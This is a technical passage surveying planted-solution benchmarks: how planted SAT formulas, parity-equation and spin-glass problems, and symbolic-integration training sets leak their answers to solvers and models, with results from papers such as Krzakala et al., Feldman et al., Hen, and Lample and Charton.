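Survey Propagation failed on balanced formulas at the same density as on random ones, even though every balanced formula had a solution. Its failure on naive formulas above a density of 5.6 is odd, because literal counts reveal more about the planted solution as density rises. Achlioptas and colleagues had found the same limit and could not explain it. A solver's failure at a given density is therefore weak evidence that the formulas no longer give away their planted solutions.

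Deceptive formulas are hard only above a certain density. Below it, they have other solutions that match the hidden assignment on fewer than half of the variables, and the misleading counts lead solvers to them. Adding clauses eliminates these solutions, and Jia and colleagues calculated that for q = 0.5 this happens at a density of at most 5.6. At q = 0.4, WalkSAT could not solve even 200-variable formulas above density 5.

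Like the brock graphs, deceptive formulas overcorrect. At q = 0.3 and density 5.5, a majority vote gets only about 27% of the variables right. Voting against the majority therefore gets about 73% right, slightly more than the ordinary vote achieves on naive formulas. If the direction of the bias is unknown, a solver can try both votes. The formula that Jia and colleagues derived for the expected number of solutions has its minimum at about 70% agreement. The reversed vote would therefore start a local search just past the barrier that makes these formulas hard. Jia and colleagues did not test such a solver. Their experiments show that deceptive formulas defeat programs that rely on literal counts, but not that the formulas are hard in general.

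### The leak moves to pairs

Balancing the literals still leaves information about the hidden assignment in pairs of literals within a clause. A literal has sign +1 if it agrees with the hidden assignment and −1 if it disagrees. In a random formula, the product of the signs of two literals from the same clause averages 0.

In a balanced formula, about 57.3% of clauses have one agreeing literal, 35.4% have two and 7.3% have three. A clause with one or two agreeing literals contains one matching pair and two mixed pairs, so its average product is −1/3. A clause with three agreeing literals has an average of +1. The overall average is

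0.927 × (−1/3) + 0.073 × 1 ≈ −0.24.

In the repaired formulas, two literals in the same clause have the same sign only 38% of the time, so the product of their signs (+1 or −1) averages −0.24. The average is −0.14 in naive formulas, so the repair makes pairs of literals leak more about the planted solution. In formulas planted with a complementary pair of solutions, the average is −0.33.

One such pair reveals very little, but a solver can combine many of them. If it has a slight reason to think that one literal agrees, it has an even slighter reason to think that the other literals in the clause disagree, and it can pass this information on through their other clauses. Belief propagation, a message-passing method simpler than Survey Propagation, does this systematically. In a formula with k literals per clause, each variable shares clauses with about k(k − 1)d others. Each step shrinks the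 signal by a factor x, the average pair product, but many neighbours contribute. The signal outgrows the random noise when k(k − 1)d × x² exceeds 1, which means when

d > 1/(k(k − 1)x²).

For balanced 3-SAT, this gives a density of 2.99. Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová (2012) derived this threshold in *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT* and concluded that balanced 3-SAT formulas are easy at every density. Above 2.99, belief propagation or simulated annealing (a random search that gradually becomes more selective) moves toward the hidden assignment if the solver uses the same clause weights as the generator. Below 2.99, the formulas behave like random ones that have few enough clauses for known methods to solve quickly.

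This overturns the earlier interpretation of the experiments. The data from Jia and colleagues support their finding that balanced formulas are exponentially hard for WalkSAT, but a solver that knows the generator's weights can use the pairs. Krzakala and colleagues rely on the cavity method from statistical physics, whose assumptions are well supported but not proven in general.

Weights that do not follow the qᵗ rule can weaken the pair leak. In balanced 3-SAT, the average product is −2/3 times the share of clauses with exactly two agreeing literals. Lowering this share from 35% to 10% shrinks the product to −0.07 and raises the threshold density from 2.99 to 37.5. Between densities 4.27 and 37.5, all solutions lie near the hidden one, and neither local search nor message passing finds them easily. In 2012, Krzakala and colleagues considered such formulas among the hardest satisfiable benchmarks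 known. If the share is zero, every clause becomes a parity constraint, and Gaussian elimination can solve the formula, as the next section explains.

### When planting is quiet

Choosing an assignment first makes a naive generator favour formulas with unusually many solutions. A formula with 200 solutions can come from 200 different starting assignments, so the generator produces it twice as often as a formula of the same size with 100 solutions. If a generator uses other clause weights, a formula's probability is proportional to a weighted count of its solutions.

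Planting is quiet when this weighted count barely varies across typical random formulas. The generator then produces nearly the same distribution of formulas as one that plants nothing, so its user gets a typical random formula and one of its solutions. Quietness is a stronger property than having balanced literals.

In graph colouring, the obvious generator is already quiet. It gives every vertex a random colour and then draws edges only between vertices of different colours. No colour has a special role, so a vertex's degree carries no information about its colour. When Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009), in *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, tested graphs with 100,000 vertices and five colours, a local search made the same progress on planted and random graphs. Quietly planted graphs can still be easy to solve. With five colours, belief propagation finds the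 hidden colouring once the average degree exceeds 16, and with three colours planted graphs are easy at every degree. Krzakala and Zdeborová noted that their approach did not yet cover satisfiability, where the obvious generator lacks the symmetry found in colouring.

The 2012 paper filled the gap by using balanced clause weights. The table gives the paper's results for the qᵗ rule, with all limits in clauses per variable. The pair products follow from the weights.

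| Literals per clause | q* | Average pair product | Quiet up to | Random formulas satisfiable up to | Hidden solution easy to find above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.618 | −0.236 | 2.99 | 4.27 | 2.99 |
| 4 | 0.839 | −0.087 | 8.40 | 9.93 | 10.91 |
| 5 | 0.928 | −0.038 | 19.30 | 21.12 | 35.40 |
| 6 | 0.966 | −0.017 | 41.3 | 43.4 | 111.1 |

Longer clauses help because forbidding one of 64 patterns distorts a formula much less than forbidding one of 8. With six literals per clause, planting stays quiet almost up to the density where random formulas stop having solutions. Beyond that density, a planted formula differs from a random one because only the planted one has a solution. But up to density 111, no local search or message-passing method in the class that Krzakala and colleagues considered can find that solution efficiently. With four literals per clause, the range where only planted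 formulas have solutions and these methods can't find them efficiently is narrow, from 9.93 to 10.91.

These limits apply to very large formulas, and most are conjectures. For four-literal clauses, earlier rigorous work implies the condition for quiet planting only up to density 7.31.

### The smallest group that leaks

*On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (Feldman, Perkins and Vempala, 2013) generalizes the step from single literals to pairs with a measure called distribution complexity. A generator's distribution complexity, r, is the size of the smallest group of literals in a clause whose signs have a nonzero average product. The naive generator has r = 1, while balanced formulas and complementary pairs have r = 2. If r = 3, single literals and pairs look random, and a solver has to examine three literals together to detect the hidden assignment.

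The following weights for 4-SAT achieve r = 3:

| Agreeing literals in the clause | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of clauses | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Average product of two signs | 0 | −1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Average product of three signs | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 1 |

On average, two of a clause's four literals agree with the planted assignment, so single literals are balanced. The pair products average 3/8 × (−1/3) + 1/8 × 1 = 0. The triple products average 3/16 − 1/16 + 1/8 = 1/4, so the assignment first leaks through triples of literals.

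The same trick does not work for 3-SAT. If single literals and pairs both look random, only the product of all three signs can carry information. All patterns with an odd number of agreeing literals must then be equally likely, and so must all patterns with an even number. The even group includes the forbidden pattern with no agreeing literals, so none of its patterns can occur, and each clause becomes a parity constraint. Any other planted 3-SAT generator whose clause patterns do not depend on the choice of variables leaks information through single literals or pairs.

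Patterns in pairs of literals limit what can be learned from testing solvers on planted formulas. *Efficient Solution of Boolean Satisfiability Problems with Digital MemComputing* (2020), for instance, tests its solver on planted 3-SAT formulas with clause weights chosen to be hard for local search. A solver that does well on these formulas can do something local search cannot, but it might only be using the pair patterns.

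Distribution complexity also determines roughly how many clauses a solver needs. *Subsampled Power Iteration* (2014), by the same three researchers, gives an algorithm that recovers the hidden assignment from about n^(r/2) log n clauses when r is at least 2, where n is the number of variables. The algorithm arranges groups of literals in a large table and finds the table's dominant direction by repeated multiplication, much like the eigenvector method for hidden cliques. When r = 1, a majority vote is enough. Complete recovery takes about n log n clauses, because every variable must appear at least once, but about √n log n clauses are enough to guess slightly better than chance.

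For r = 2, efficient methods also need about n log n clauses to find the hidden assignment. For r = 3, they need about n^1.5, which for 10,000 variables is a million clauses, or 100 per variable, before constants and logarithms. About n log n clauses are enough to make the hidden assignment the only solution. Between n log n and n^1.5 clauses, the formula therefore has only one solution, but no known efficient method finds it except in special cases such as parity constraints.

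Feldman and colleagues proved a matching lower bound for statistical algorithms, which use only limited information about random clauses, such as the average value of some function, rather than the clauses themselves. Many standard methods can work this way, including simulated annealing, most convex optimisation and common eigenvector methods. The bound applies even to detecting that a formula was planted, which might have been easier than recovering the solution.

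Gaussian elimination is not a statistical algorithm, so the bound does not cover it. Feldman and colleagues first conjectured that every efficient method needs about n^(r/2) clauses unless the generator's clause patterns have a simple algebraic form. Applebaum and Lovett refuted this by combining Gaussian elimination with guesses for some of the variables. The revised conjecture covers generators that mix in a fixed share of random clauses, which disrupts algebraic methods. But the hidden assignment violates one in 2ᵏ of those random clauses on average, so the formula may no longer have a solution. A benchmark maker who needs guaranteed satisfiability cannot use this protection as it stands.

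### Planting several solutions

A test with a single hidden solution may be unrepresentative, and one with several nearly identical solutions may favor solvers that exploit the similarity. *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* describes a way to plant many solutions while choosing exactly how they differ.

Earlier generators choose the k variables of a clause first and then draw its agreement pattern independently, so they cannot add a second solution that differs from the first on exactly k variables. For any allowed pattern, the clause's variables can be chosen so that every agreeing literal uses a variable on which the two solutions differ and every disagreeing literal uses one on which they match. The second solution then makes every literal false. Such a clause will sometimes appear because the generator combines all allowed patterns with all sets of variables.

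The new method lets the pattern depend on the variables. To plant one solution, it draws the negations at random, requiring that an odd number of the clause's literals agree with the solution. At least one literal therefore agrees, so the solution satisfies the clause. To plant several solutions, it imposes several such conditions, each on a different subset of the clause's positions.

Suppose a clause has three literals and the generator has to plant three solutions. The generator groups the solutions by whether they set an even or odd number of the first two variables to true. One group contains at least two solutions, and a parity condition on the first two literals guarantees that every solution in that group makes at least one of those literals true. At most one solution is left, and a condition on the last two literals ensures that it also satisfies the clause. Since each condition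 covers at least half of the remaining solutions, t conditions are enough for 2ᵗ − 1 planted solutions.

If two subsets share all but one position each, their conditions can combine into a fixed relation between two literals, which is a pair leak. To prevent this, the method takes its subsets from an error-correcting code, a set of bit strings that differ from one another in many places. If every pair of strings in the code differs in at least r places, every group of fewer than r negations in a clause is completely random.

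Adding solutions lowers r. With seven literals per clause, standard codes allow one solution with r = 7, seven solutions with r = 4, or fifteen with r = 3. The lower bound then protects formulas with up to about n^3.5, n², or n^1.5 clauses, respectively.

The guarantee covers only statistical algorithms, as does the bound of Feldman and colleagues that it extends. Because the construction consists of parity conditions, Gaussian elimination solves the formulas unless the generator adds noise. The user also cannot choose the exact solutions, because a solver could check any that were known in advance. Instead, the generator flips the values of the same random set of variables in all the solutions, which preserves the differences between them but makes them unpredictable.

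According to the paper, DARPA's QuICC, a US defence research programme on energy-efficient solvers, used the generator, and the generator's formulas were among the hardest in the project.

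## Spin-glass and parity-equation benchmarks

Counting literals and pairs of literals doesn't reveal an assignment planted in parity constraints, but Gaussian elimination solves the constraints quickly. Physicists have used this contrast to build benchmarks for new kinds of computing hardware.

A spin glass is a model of a disordered magnet. Each spin points up (+1) or down (−1), and each coupling between two spins favours either equal or opposite directions. The couplings conflict, so no arrangement satisfies them all. Finding the arrangement with the lowest energy, called the ground state, is NP-hard in general.

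Several companies build machines for this task. D-Wave's quantum annealers use quantum effects to look for low-energy arrangements, and Fujitsu's Digital Annealer runs a related search on a conventional chip. To time such a machine, a tester has to recognise the ground state when it appears, but the ground state of a large random spin glass may be unknown. Hen (2019) writes in *Equation Planting* that planted problems had generally turned out too easy, while nobody could verify the ground states of the hard problems.

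### Four equations with one solution

Equation planting starts from sums that are either even (0) or odd (1). Choose a = b = 1 and c = d = 0, and write down four sums:

1. a + b + c = 0
2. a + b + d = 0
3. a + c + d = 1
4. b + c + d = 1

Each equation has three variables and each variable appears in three equations, a format called 3-regular 3-XORSAT. As a SAT formula, the first equation becomes

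(¬a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (a ∨ ¬b ∨ c) ∧ (a ∨ b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c).

When a three-variable parity equation is written as four clauses, each variable appears twice with a negation and twice without, so a majority vote on its signs always ties. Each combination of signs for two variables appears exactly once, so counting pairs of signs doesn't reveal the planted answer either. In a large random system, the right-hand sides of a variable's equations don't reveal its value, because the other variables in them are equally likely to be 0 or 1.

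Gaussian elimination combines equations to remove variables. Adding the first two cancels a and b and leaves c + d = 0. The third equation then gives a = 1 and the fourth gives b = 1. Putting these into the first gives c = 0, so d = 0. For n variables this takes at most about n³ steps, or a billion simple operations for 1,000 variables.

When a system has as many equations as variables and exactly one solution, no test can detect that the answer was planted. Each possible list of right-hand sides belongs to exactly one answer, so a random planted answer produces completely random right-hand sides. The answer is still easy to recover.

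### Local search on parity equations

Hen turns the equations into a spin problem by giving each one an energy term that is lowest when the equation holds. Most hardware handles only pairs of spins, so Hen replaces each three-spin term with a small network of the three spins and one auxiliary spin. A system of n equations in n variables therefore becomes a spin glass with 2n spins.

Solvers that improve an assignment step by step get almost no guidance. With 10,000 equations, a random assignment violates about 5,000. An assignment that matches the planted one on 55% of the variables violates 4,995 on average, and one that matches on 60% violates 4,960. Both differences are smaller than the chance variation, which is about 50.

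Hen tested parallel tempering, which runs copies of a random search at different temperatures and swaps them so that stuck copies can escape. The median time grew like e^(0.13n), doubling with about every five added variables. The low-energy arrangements where the search got stuck differed from the ground state in about 60% of the spins, compared with 50% for a random arrangement, so having nearly the lowest energy did not mean the search was close to the answer.

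In *3-Regular 3-XORSAT Planted Solutions Benchmark of Classical and Quantum Heuristic Optimizers*, Kowalsky, Albash and colleagues (2021) compared six solvers on this kind of problem. They fitted each solver's time to 10^(αn + β), where n is now the number of spins after the conversion, which is twice the number of original variables.

| Solver | Runs on | α | Added spins that double the time |
|---|---|---|---|
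| SATonGPU | graphics processor | 0.0171 | 18 |
| Fujitsu Digital Annealer | special-purpose chip | 0.0190 | 16 |
| Toshiba Simulated Bifurcation Machine | graphics processor | 0.0234 | 13 |
| Parallel tempering | one processor core | 0.0248 | 12 |
| Virtual MemComputing Machine | standard computer | 0.025 | 12 |
| D-Wave Advantage | quantum annealer | 0.08 | 4 |

The Fujitsu and Toshiba figures are for the 75th percentile of solution times and the rest are for the median, but the two hardly differ for parallel tempering. The D-Wave figure has an uncertainty of ±0.04.

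All six solvers need exponential time. Going from 500 to 1,000 variables multiplies the work of Gaussian elimination by 8. The same increase would multiply the running time of parallel tempering by about 10²⁵, if the fit holds at that size.

SATonGPU worked on the original three-variable equations and ran 327,680 copies of its search at once, which made it about 100,000 times faster. Kowalsky and colleagues saw this as a warning against relying on one problem family, because the family's simple structure had made such a highly tuned program possible.

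Hen warned that a solver given only the spin problem could still recover the equations. In the published conversion, the solver can start by counting each spin's neighbours, because an auxiliary spin has exactly three while an ordinary spin usually has nine. The auxiliary spin's three neighbours are the variables of one equation, and the signs of its couplings and of its own bias toward up or down give the right-hand side. Hen suggested disguises such as varying the conversion, weighting the terms at random, mixing equations of different lengths and adding other terms with the same ground state, but left open whether any disguise is provably hard to undo.

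### Planar grids and the charge of cheating

D-Wave's researchers tested the 2000Q annealer on planted problems that were difficult for many standard search programs. They coupled the eight quantum bits in each cell of the chip so strongly that the cell acted as one spin. The cells form a square grid, so the problem is planar, meaning it can be drawn on a flat sheet without crossing lines.

Mandrà, Katzgraber and Thomas (2017), in *The pitfalls of planar spin-glass benchmarks*, showed that an exact method solves planar spin-glass problems in polynomial time. A square of the grid is frustrated if no setting of its four spins satisfies all four couplings. In any arrangement of the spins, a frustrated square has an odd number of violated couplings on its border and every other square has an even number. The violated couplings therefore form chains that run from one frustrated square to another,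 or to the edge of the grid. A standard matching algorithm finds the ground state exactly by pairing up the ends of these chains so that the total strength of the violated couplings is as small as possible.

The annealer was fast on small grids, but its running time grew exponentially with grid size. The chip held at most 16 × 16 cells, while Mandrà and colleagues ran the matching method on grids of up to 256 × 256. They estimated that matching would be about 1,000 times faster than the annealer on problems with twice as many spins as the chip could hold.

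They anticipated the objection that exploiting the grid is cheating because the annealer works on the full chip layout. They answered that a program can first find the tightly bound cells and then apply matching, which would still take polynomial time but would no longer guarantee an exact answer. They also argued that anyone claiming a speed-up of many orders of magnitude has to include the best classical method in the comparison. To fix the benchmark, they proposed binding quantum bits across neighbouring cells instead, which gives most spins ten neighbours and makes the problem nonplanar.

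Parity equations and planar grids have structural leaks, meaning that a property shared by every instance in the family lets an exact algorithm find the answer, even when planting has not shifted any simple count. The degree leak in hidden cliques and the literal leak in naive 3-SAT are statistical, because planting shifts an average and a solver exploits the shift.

It is debatable whether using an efficient special-purpose algorithm should count as exploiting a leak. Gaussian elimination works on every parity system, planted or not, and can prove that a system has no solution. It is the right method for a test of solving parity equations. It becomes a shortcut if the score is meant to measure general optimisation, because a program that recognises parity equations and eliminates variables can score perfectly and still fail on an ordinary spin glass.

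The answer therefore depends on what the score is meant to show. The table above is a reasonable comparison of search methods that do not use linear algebra. It could not show that a machine outperforms classical computing, because an ordinary laptop can solve the same problems by Gaussian elimination.

### Planting with tiles

An older way to plant a ground state is to add up many small loops of couplings, all chosen to share one ground state. Hamze, Jacob and colleagues (2017) explain in *From Near to Eternity* why this gives the answer away. The planted state satisfies most couplings in each loop, so where loops overlap, couplings that agree with the answer tend to reinforce one another. Strong couplings are therefore statistical hints about the answer.

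Tile planting divides a cubic lattice into small cubes that share corners but no edges, so the generator never adds couplings from different cubes together. It chooses the couplings in each cube so that "all spins up" is one of the cube's lowest-energy states. That arrangement therefore has the lowest possible energy for the whole lattice. To move the answer, the generator uses gauge randomisation. It flips randomly chosen spins in the planted state and reverses the sign of every coupling between a flipped and an unflipped spin.

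In lattices of 8 × 8 × 8 spins, the hardest tile mixtures were roughly 100 to 1,000 times harder than ordinary random spin glasses. Hamze and colleagues measured hardness by how few of the starting copies in a population-based search had descendants at the end. The matching method does not apply in three dimensions.

Planar methods do apply to the flat version, which Perera, Hamze and colleagues studied on square grids in *Computational hardness of spin-glass problems with tile-planted solutions* (2019). They accepted this because most general search programs do not use planarity. They noted that adding a bias to individual spins would stop the planar methods from working, but called such changes superficial.

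The flat version also has a leak that a solver can exploit without a matching algorithm. Its couplings have strength 1 or 2, and the planted state violates one coupling per tile, always one of strength 1. Every strong coupling therefore shows whether its two spins agree in the planted state, even after gauge randomisation. In the easiest tile type, three of the four couplings are strong, so a solver can follow them from spin to spin and work out the whole planted state. The other types have two, one or no strong couplings. The cubic version avoids this leak by giving all couplings the same strength.

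Planting remains easy to detect on the square grids. Half of the squares are tiles, and every tile is frustrated. The squares between them are frustrated with probability 15/32, so about 73% of all squares are frustrated, compared with 50% when every coupling has a random sign. Gauge randomisation cannot change this fraction, because flipping a spin reverses the signs of two couplings in each square it belongs to, which leaves the square's frustration unchanged.

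### The Wishart ensemble

Hamze, Raymond and colleagues (2019), in *Wishart planted ensemble*, hide the answer in a spin glass where every pair of spins has a coupling. The generator picks a planted state t, a list of N values of +1 or −1. It then draws M random vectors w, each orthogonal to t, which means that the products w₁t₁, w₂t₂ and so on add up to zero. The energy of an arrangement s is

E(s) = (1/2N) × the sum of (w · s)² over all M vectors.

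Squares cannot be negative and t makes every square zero, so t is a ground state. Expanding the squares gives the couplings and also diagonal terms, in which a spin is multiplied by itself. A spin's square is always 1, so the diagonal terms add only a constant, and the generator removes them.

With the diagonal in place, linear algebra finds every vector orthogonal to all the w's. If M is N − 1 or more, the only such vectors are multiples of t, and their signs give the answer. Removing the diagonal blocks this direct calculation, but often not for long. When M = 1, the coupling between spins i and j is proportional to wᵢwⱼ, and

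wᵢ² = (wᵢwⱼ)(wᵢwₖ) / (wⱼwₖ),

so three couplings restore a missing diagonal entry. A similar calculation with determinants works whenever M is below N/2. When M is well above N, the diagonal entries are nearly equal, so removing them barely changes the eigenvectors, and the leading one should still point close to t.

For small M, however, restoring the diagonal does not give the answer. Linear algebra narrows the search to the vectors orthogonal to all the w's, which fill a space of N − M dimensions, but the solver still has to find one whose entries are all +1 or −1. For M = 1, this means splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is closely related to the subset-sum problem. Hamze and colleagues note that a technique called lattice reduction solves many subset-sum problems when the numbers are very large.

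The difficulty depends on the ratio α = M/N. Above α = 1, a search that cools gradually can move toward the planted state. Below 1, disordered arrangements can still trap the search at every temperature, and the region from which it can reach the answer shrinks as α falls. But problems with the very smallest M are easy again, because computers store numbers with limited precision and many arrangements then appear to have the planted energy.

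For N = 32, the peak was at M = 3, where parallel tempering typically took about five minutes. At N = 64, it failed to find even an approximate solution in about 11 hours. These times reflect the difficulty for local search. For N = 32 and M = 3, a solver could restore the diagonal, list the 65,536 settings of each half of the spins, and look for a pair of settings, one from each half, whose contributions cancel. That should take less than a second, although the lists grow as 2^(N/2) and become impractical for much larger N.

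The standard construction also leaks the answer more crudely, by placing it at "all up" unless someone moves it. *Soft vector spins with dimensional annealing for combinatorial optimization* (2026) still describes this state as the ground state of its tile-planted and Wishart problems. Hellstern, Schacht and Zaefferer (2026) show the effect of location in *Comparing classical and quantum QUBO solvers*. In their main benchmark, where the Wishart answers were strings of zeros, the commercial solver Gurobi matched the best known energy on all 180 problems. After they moved the answers to random positions, Gurobi found only four of ten answers at 48 variables and proved none optimal. Parallel tempering found all ten in every run with a 60-second limit. Moving the answers leaves the set of energies unchanged apart from a constant, so it would not have affected a solver that treats 0 and 1 alike.

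### Adding noise and mixing constraints

Hellstern and colleagues spread their main benchmark over ten problem families, so an algorithm that exploits one family's structure can gain only part of the score. They tested larger Wishart problems separately, at two settings. On the harder setting, none of the classical methods they tried found the ground state at any sampled size from 72 variables up. Those methods were general-purpose, so the result doesn't show how well a solver built around the orthogonal vectors could perform.

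Another option is to mix types of constraints within one problem. In Hen's 2026 factoring formulas, about half of the constraints are parity equations and the rest are "and" relations. Gaussian elimination can't process the "and" relations, so it no longer solves the problem by itself. *Planted-Solution Pauli Hamiltonians as a Quantum Benchmarking Primitive* (2026) applies a similar idea to quantum problems. Its generator can embed planted SAT formulas and releases only an expanded form of the problem, in which the planted structure is not apparent.

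Noise makes Gaussian elimination unreliable. In the four-equation example, changing the last right-hand side from 1 to 0 changes the solution to a = c = d = 1 and b = 0, so one wrong equation gives three of the four variables the wrong value. With more equations than variables, the planted answer can still violate the fewest equations, but elimination does not identify which equations are wrong.

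*Generating Hard Ising Instances With Planted Solutions Using Post-Quantum Cryptographic Protocols* (Mandrà, Munoz-Bauza and colleagues, 2023) describes a generator that builds such problems from the McEliece encryption scheme. The generator starts with an error-correcting code, scrambles its equations with a secret key, and flips few enough right-hand sides that the planted answer is guaranteed to be the only best one. In the paper's tests, local search on k variables took time proportional to 2ᵏ, no better than trying every assignment.

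Linear algebra still helps solve the equations after noise is added. Stern's algorithm, a known attack on the encryption scheme, repeatedly looks for a set of equations with few or no errors and solves those. For N equations in k variables, its running time grows at worst like 2^(0.056N), which is exponential but far less than local search needs when k is close to N. Scrambling also increases the hardware required, because the scrambled equations involve many variables at once. Converting them to interactions between pairs of spins can require k(N − k + 1) spins, or 2,550 for a problem with 50 variables and 100 equations.

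## Symbolic integration and expression length

Integration is harder than differentiation, much as factoring the product of two primes is harder than multiplying them. Differentiation finds a function's rate of change by a few fixed rules, which a computer can apply to any formula almost instantly. Integration works back from the rate of change to the function and has no such simple recipe. Some formulas, such as e^(x²), have no integral that can be written in terms of the usual functions. Checking a proposed integral is much easier than finding one, because a program can differentiate it and compare the result with the original formula.

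A generator can plant an integral by writing down a random function and differentiating it. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, used this method and two others to generate training data for transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They then took models trained on problems from one generator and tested them on problems from another.

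### Three ways to make an integration problem

All three generators start from random expressions with up to 15 operations. They can contain the variable x, whole numbers from −5 to 5, the four arithmetic operations and 15 functions such as sine, logarithm and square root.

The forward generator uses a random expression as the problem and integrates it with SymPy, a free computer algebra program. It discards the expression if SymPy fails. The backward generator uses a random expression as the answer and differentiates it to get the problem.

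The third generator uses integration by parts, a rule that derives new integrals from known ones. If f and g are the derivatives of F and G, then

∫Fg = FG − ∫fG.

With F = x and G = −cos(x), for example, the known integral of −cos(x) gives ∫x sin(x) = −x cos(x) + sin(x).

Forward and backward problems differ in length because both integration and differentiation tend to make expressions longer. One example is x³ sin(x), which has three operations: a power, a sine and a multiplication.

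- Its derivative, 3x² sin(x) + x³ cos(x), has 8 operations.
- Its integral, −x³ cos(x) + 3x² sin(x) + 6x cos(x) − 6 sin(x), has 15.

The forward generator would use x³ sin(x) as the problem and produce a longer answer, while the backward generator would use it as the answer and produce a longer problem. The table gives the average lengths in symbols.

| Generator | Training problems | Problem length | Answer length |
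|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 20 million | 18.9 | 49.6 |
| Backward | 40 million | 70.2 | 21.3 |
| By parts | 20 million | 17.5 | 26.4 |

Functions nested inside one another widen the gap. The derivative of sin(sin(sin(x))), for example, is

cos(x) · cos(sin(x)) · cos(sin(sin(x))),

which has 8 operations instead of 3. Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, points out that the derivative of an expression of length n usually has a length of order n², unless the expression consists mostly of sums.

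Knowing the length of an answer greatly narrows the search. With these ingredients, each extra operation multiplies the number of possible expressions by more than 100, except among the shortest expressions. If the answer is expected to be short, a solver can skip the longer expressions, which are nearly all of the possibilities.

### Training on one generator and testing on another

Lample and Charton let the model propose up to 50 answers to each problem and counted the problem as solved if any was correct. The table gives the percentage solved.

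| Training data | Forward problems | Backward problems | By-parts problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

Each model did very well on new problems from its own generator, but the forward-trained model solved only 17.2% of backward problems and the backward-trained model solved 27.5% of forward ones. The backward-trained model failed even on simple functions like x⁵ sin(x).

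Lample and Charton attribute the drop to expression length, because a model trained on backward problems learns that integration shortens expressions, which is wrong for forward problems. The by-parts column fits this explanation, since by-parts problems are about as short as forward ones and the forward-trained model solved 88.9% of them.

Other differences between the generators could also contribute. Written out, the integral of x⁵ sin(x) has six terms and about 25 operations, while the backward generator starts from answers with at most 15. The backward-trained model's training data therefore probably included no problem of this kind, and its failure may reflect that gap as much as a learned bias about length. The forward-trained model, in turn, learned only from problems that SymPy could solve, and SymPy solves only 30% of the backward test problems, though the model did solve some problems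 that SymPy could not. Lample and Charton did not report a comparison of the models on forward and backward problems of equal length, which would help separate these explanations.

### The comparison with Mathematica

The paper's best-known result is that the model outperformed commercial algebra software. On 500 integration problems, it solved 98.4% with a single guess, compared with 84.0% for Mathematica, 67.4% for Maple and 65.2% for Matlab. Mathematica had 30 seconds per problem. Extending the limit to three minutes raised its score only to 84.6%, and 1.6% of problems still timed out.

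All 500 problems came from the backward generator, which had also supplied millions of the model's training problems. Lample and Charton left out forward problems because SymPy, an algebra program, had already solved every one of them. That was reasonable, but the choice of generator decides whether SymPy or the model comes out ahead. SymPy solves 30% of backward problems and, by construction, all forward ones. The model trained on all three generators solves 99.7% of backward problems and 94.3% of forward ones.

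One problem that defeated both Mathematica and Matlab was to integrate

(16x³ − 42x² + 2x) / √(−16x⁸ + 112x⁷ − 204x⁶ + 28x⁵ − x⁴ + 1).

The answer is arcsin(4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²). The numerator is the derivative of the polynomial inside the arcsine, and the expression under the root is 1 minus the square of that polynomial, multiplied out. When Lample and Charton rewrote the expression under the root as 1 minus the square, Mathematica solved the problem too.

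The derivative of any nested function contains traces of the inner function, which students look for when they integrate by substitution. This pattern is inherent to differentiation, so using it is a legitimate skill. But the backward generator produces only exact derivatives of fairly short functions, so this skill helps far more on its problems than it would on a broader test.

Davis proposed the narrower claim that the model beats Mathematica on enormously complex functions of x whose integral is a much smaller elementary function with no constants except integers from −5 to 5. Davis also suggested a second possible leak. The derivative of three nested functions is a product of three factors, which a differentiation program probably writes in a fixed order. A model trained on that order might fail on the other five. Shuffling the factors would be an easy test, but Davis knew of nobody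 who had tried it.

The backward generator also leaves out classes of problems. The function sin²(e^(e^x)) + cos²(e^(e^x)) always equals 1, so its integral is x. Neither the backward nor the by-parts generator can produce this problem, and the forward generator is extremely unlikely to. Charton told Davis that the system did not simplify problems first and so could not have solved such trick questions.

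### Near-duplicates and small changes

Even a test on new problems from the same generator can overstate a model's skill if the problems closely resemble the training data. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?*, Piotrowski, Urban and colleagues (2019) replaced every number in Lample and Charton's data with the same placeholder and ignored plus and minus signs. After this, only 75% of backward test problems, 35% of forward ones and 24% of by-parts ones had no match in the training data. The rest differed from a training problem only in their numbers and signs.

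These near-duplicates cannot explain most of the accuracy. The forward-trained model failed on 3.8% of forward problems. Even if all those failures were among the 35% of problems without a near-duplicate, it would still have solved about 89% of that group. The same calculation gives about 98% for by-parts problems, where accuracy was 99.5%. But the masking would miss looser resemblances, such as two problems that differ by one extra term.

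Welleck, West and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, tested whether the model had learned general rules of integration. They used the version trained on all three generators and made new problems by changing coefficients, adding solved problems together or increasing the length. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the model failed.

| Problems | First guess wrong | All ten guesses wrong |
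|---|---|---|
| x⁴² times a number from 1 to 100 | 45.5 | 6.1 |
| a cos(bx), with a and b from 1 to 100 | 28.2 | 20.7 |
| A solved problem times a number from 1 to 100 | 16.3 | 5.8 |
| Sum of two solved problems | 15.0 | 14.5 |
| Sum of four solved problems | 79.2 | 69.0 |
| Random problems with 35 operations | 59.2 | 49.0 |

The model integrated 30 cos(39x) correctly but not 17 cos(83x), although both require only dividing the first number by the second and changing cosine to sine. It never failed on a ln(bx), whose integral only requires copying the two numbers into a fixed pattern. Its failures on sums are more serious, because the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals. Welleck and colleagues combined problems short enough that their sums stayed within the lengths seen in training, so length alone does not explain these failures.

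This brittleness shows that a model can score above 94% on all three generators without reliably applying some of the simplest rules of integration. It does not show that the model was relying on traces of a generator, since much of the brittleness could come from weak arithmetic or from the way transformers learn.

### Does mixing generators solve the problem?

Lample and Charton argue that the poor results across generators only look like a failure to generalise. They think the model learns the particular properties of its generator's data, and that adding data from the other generators corrects the problem.

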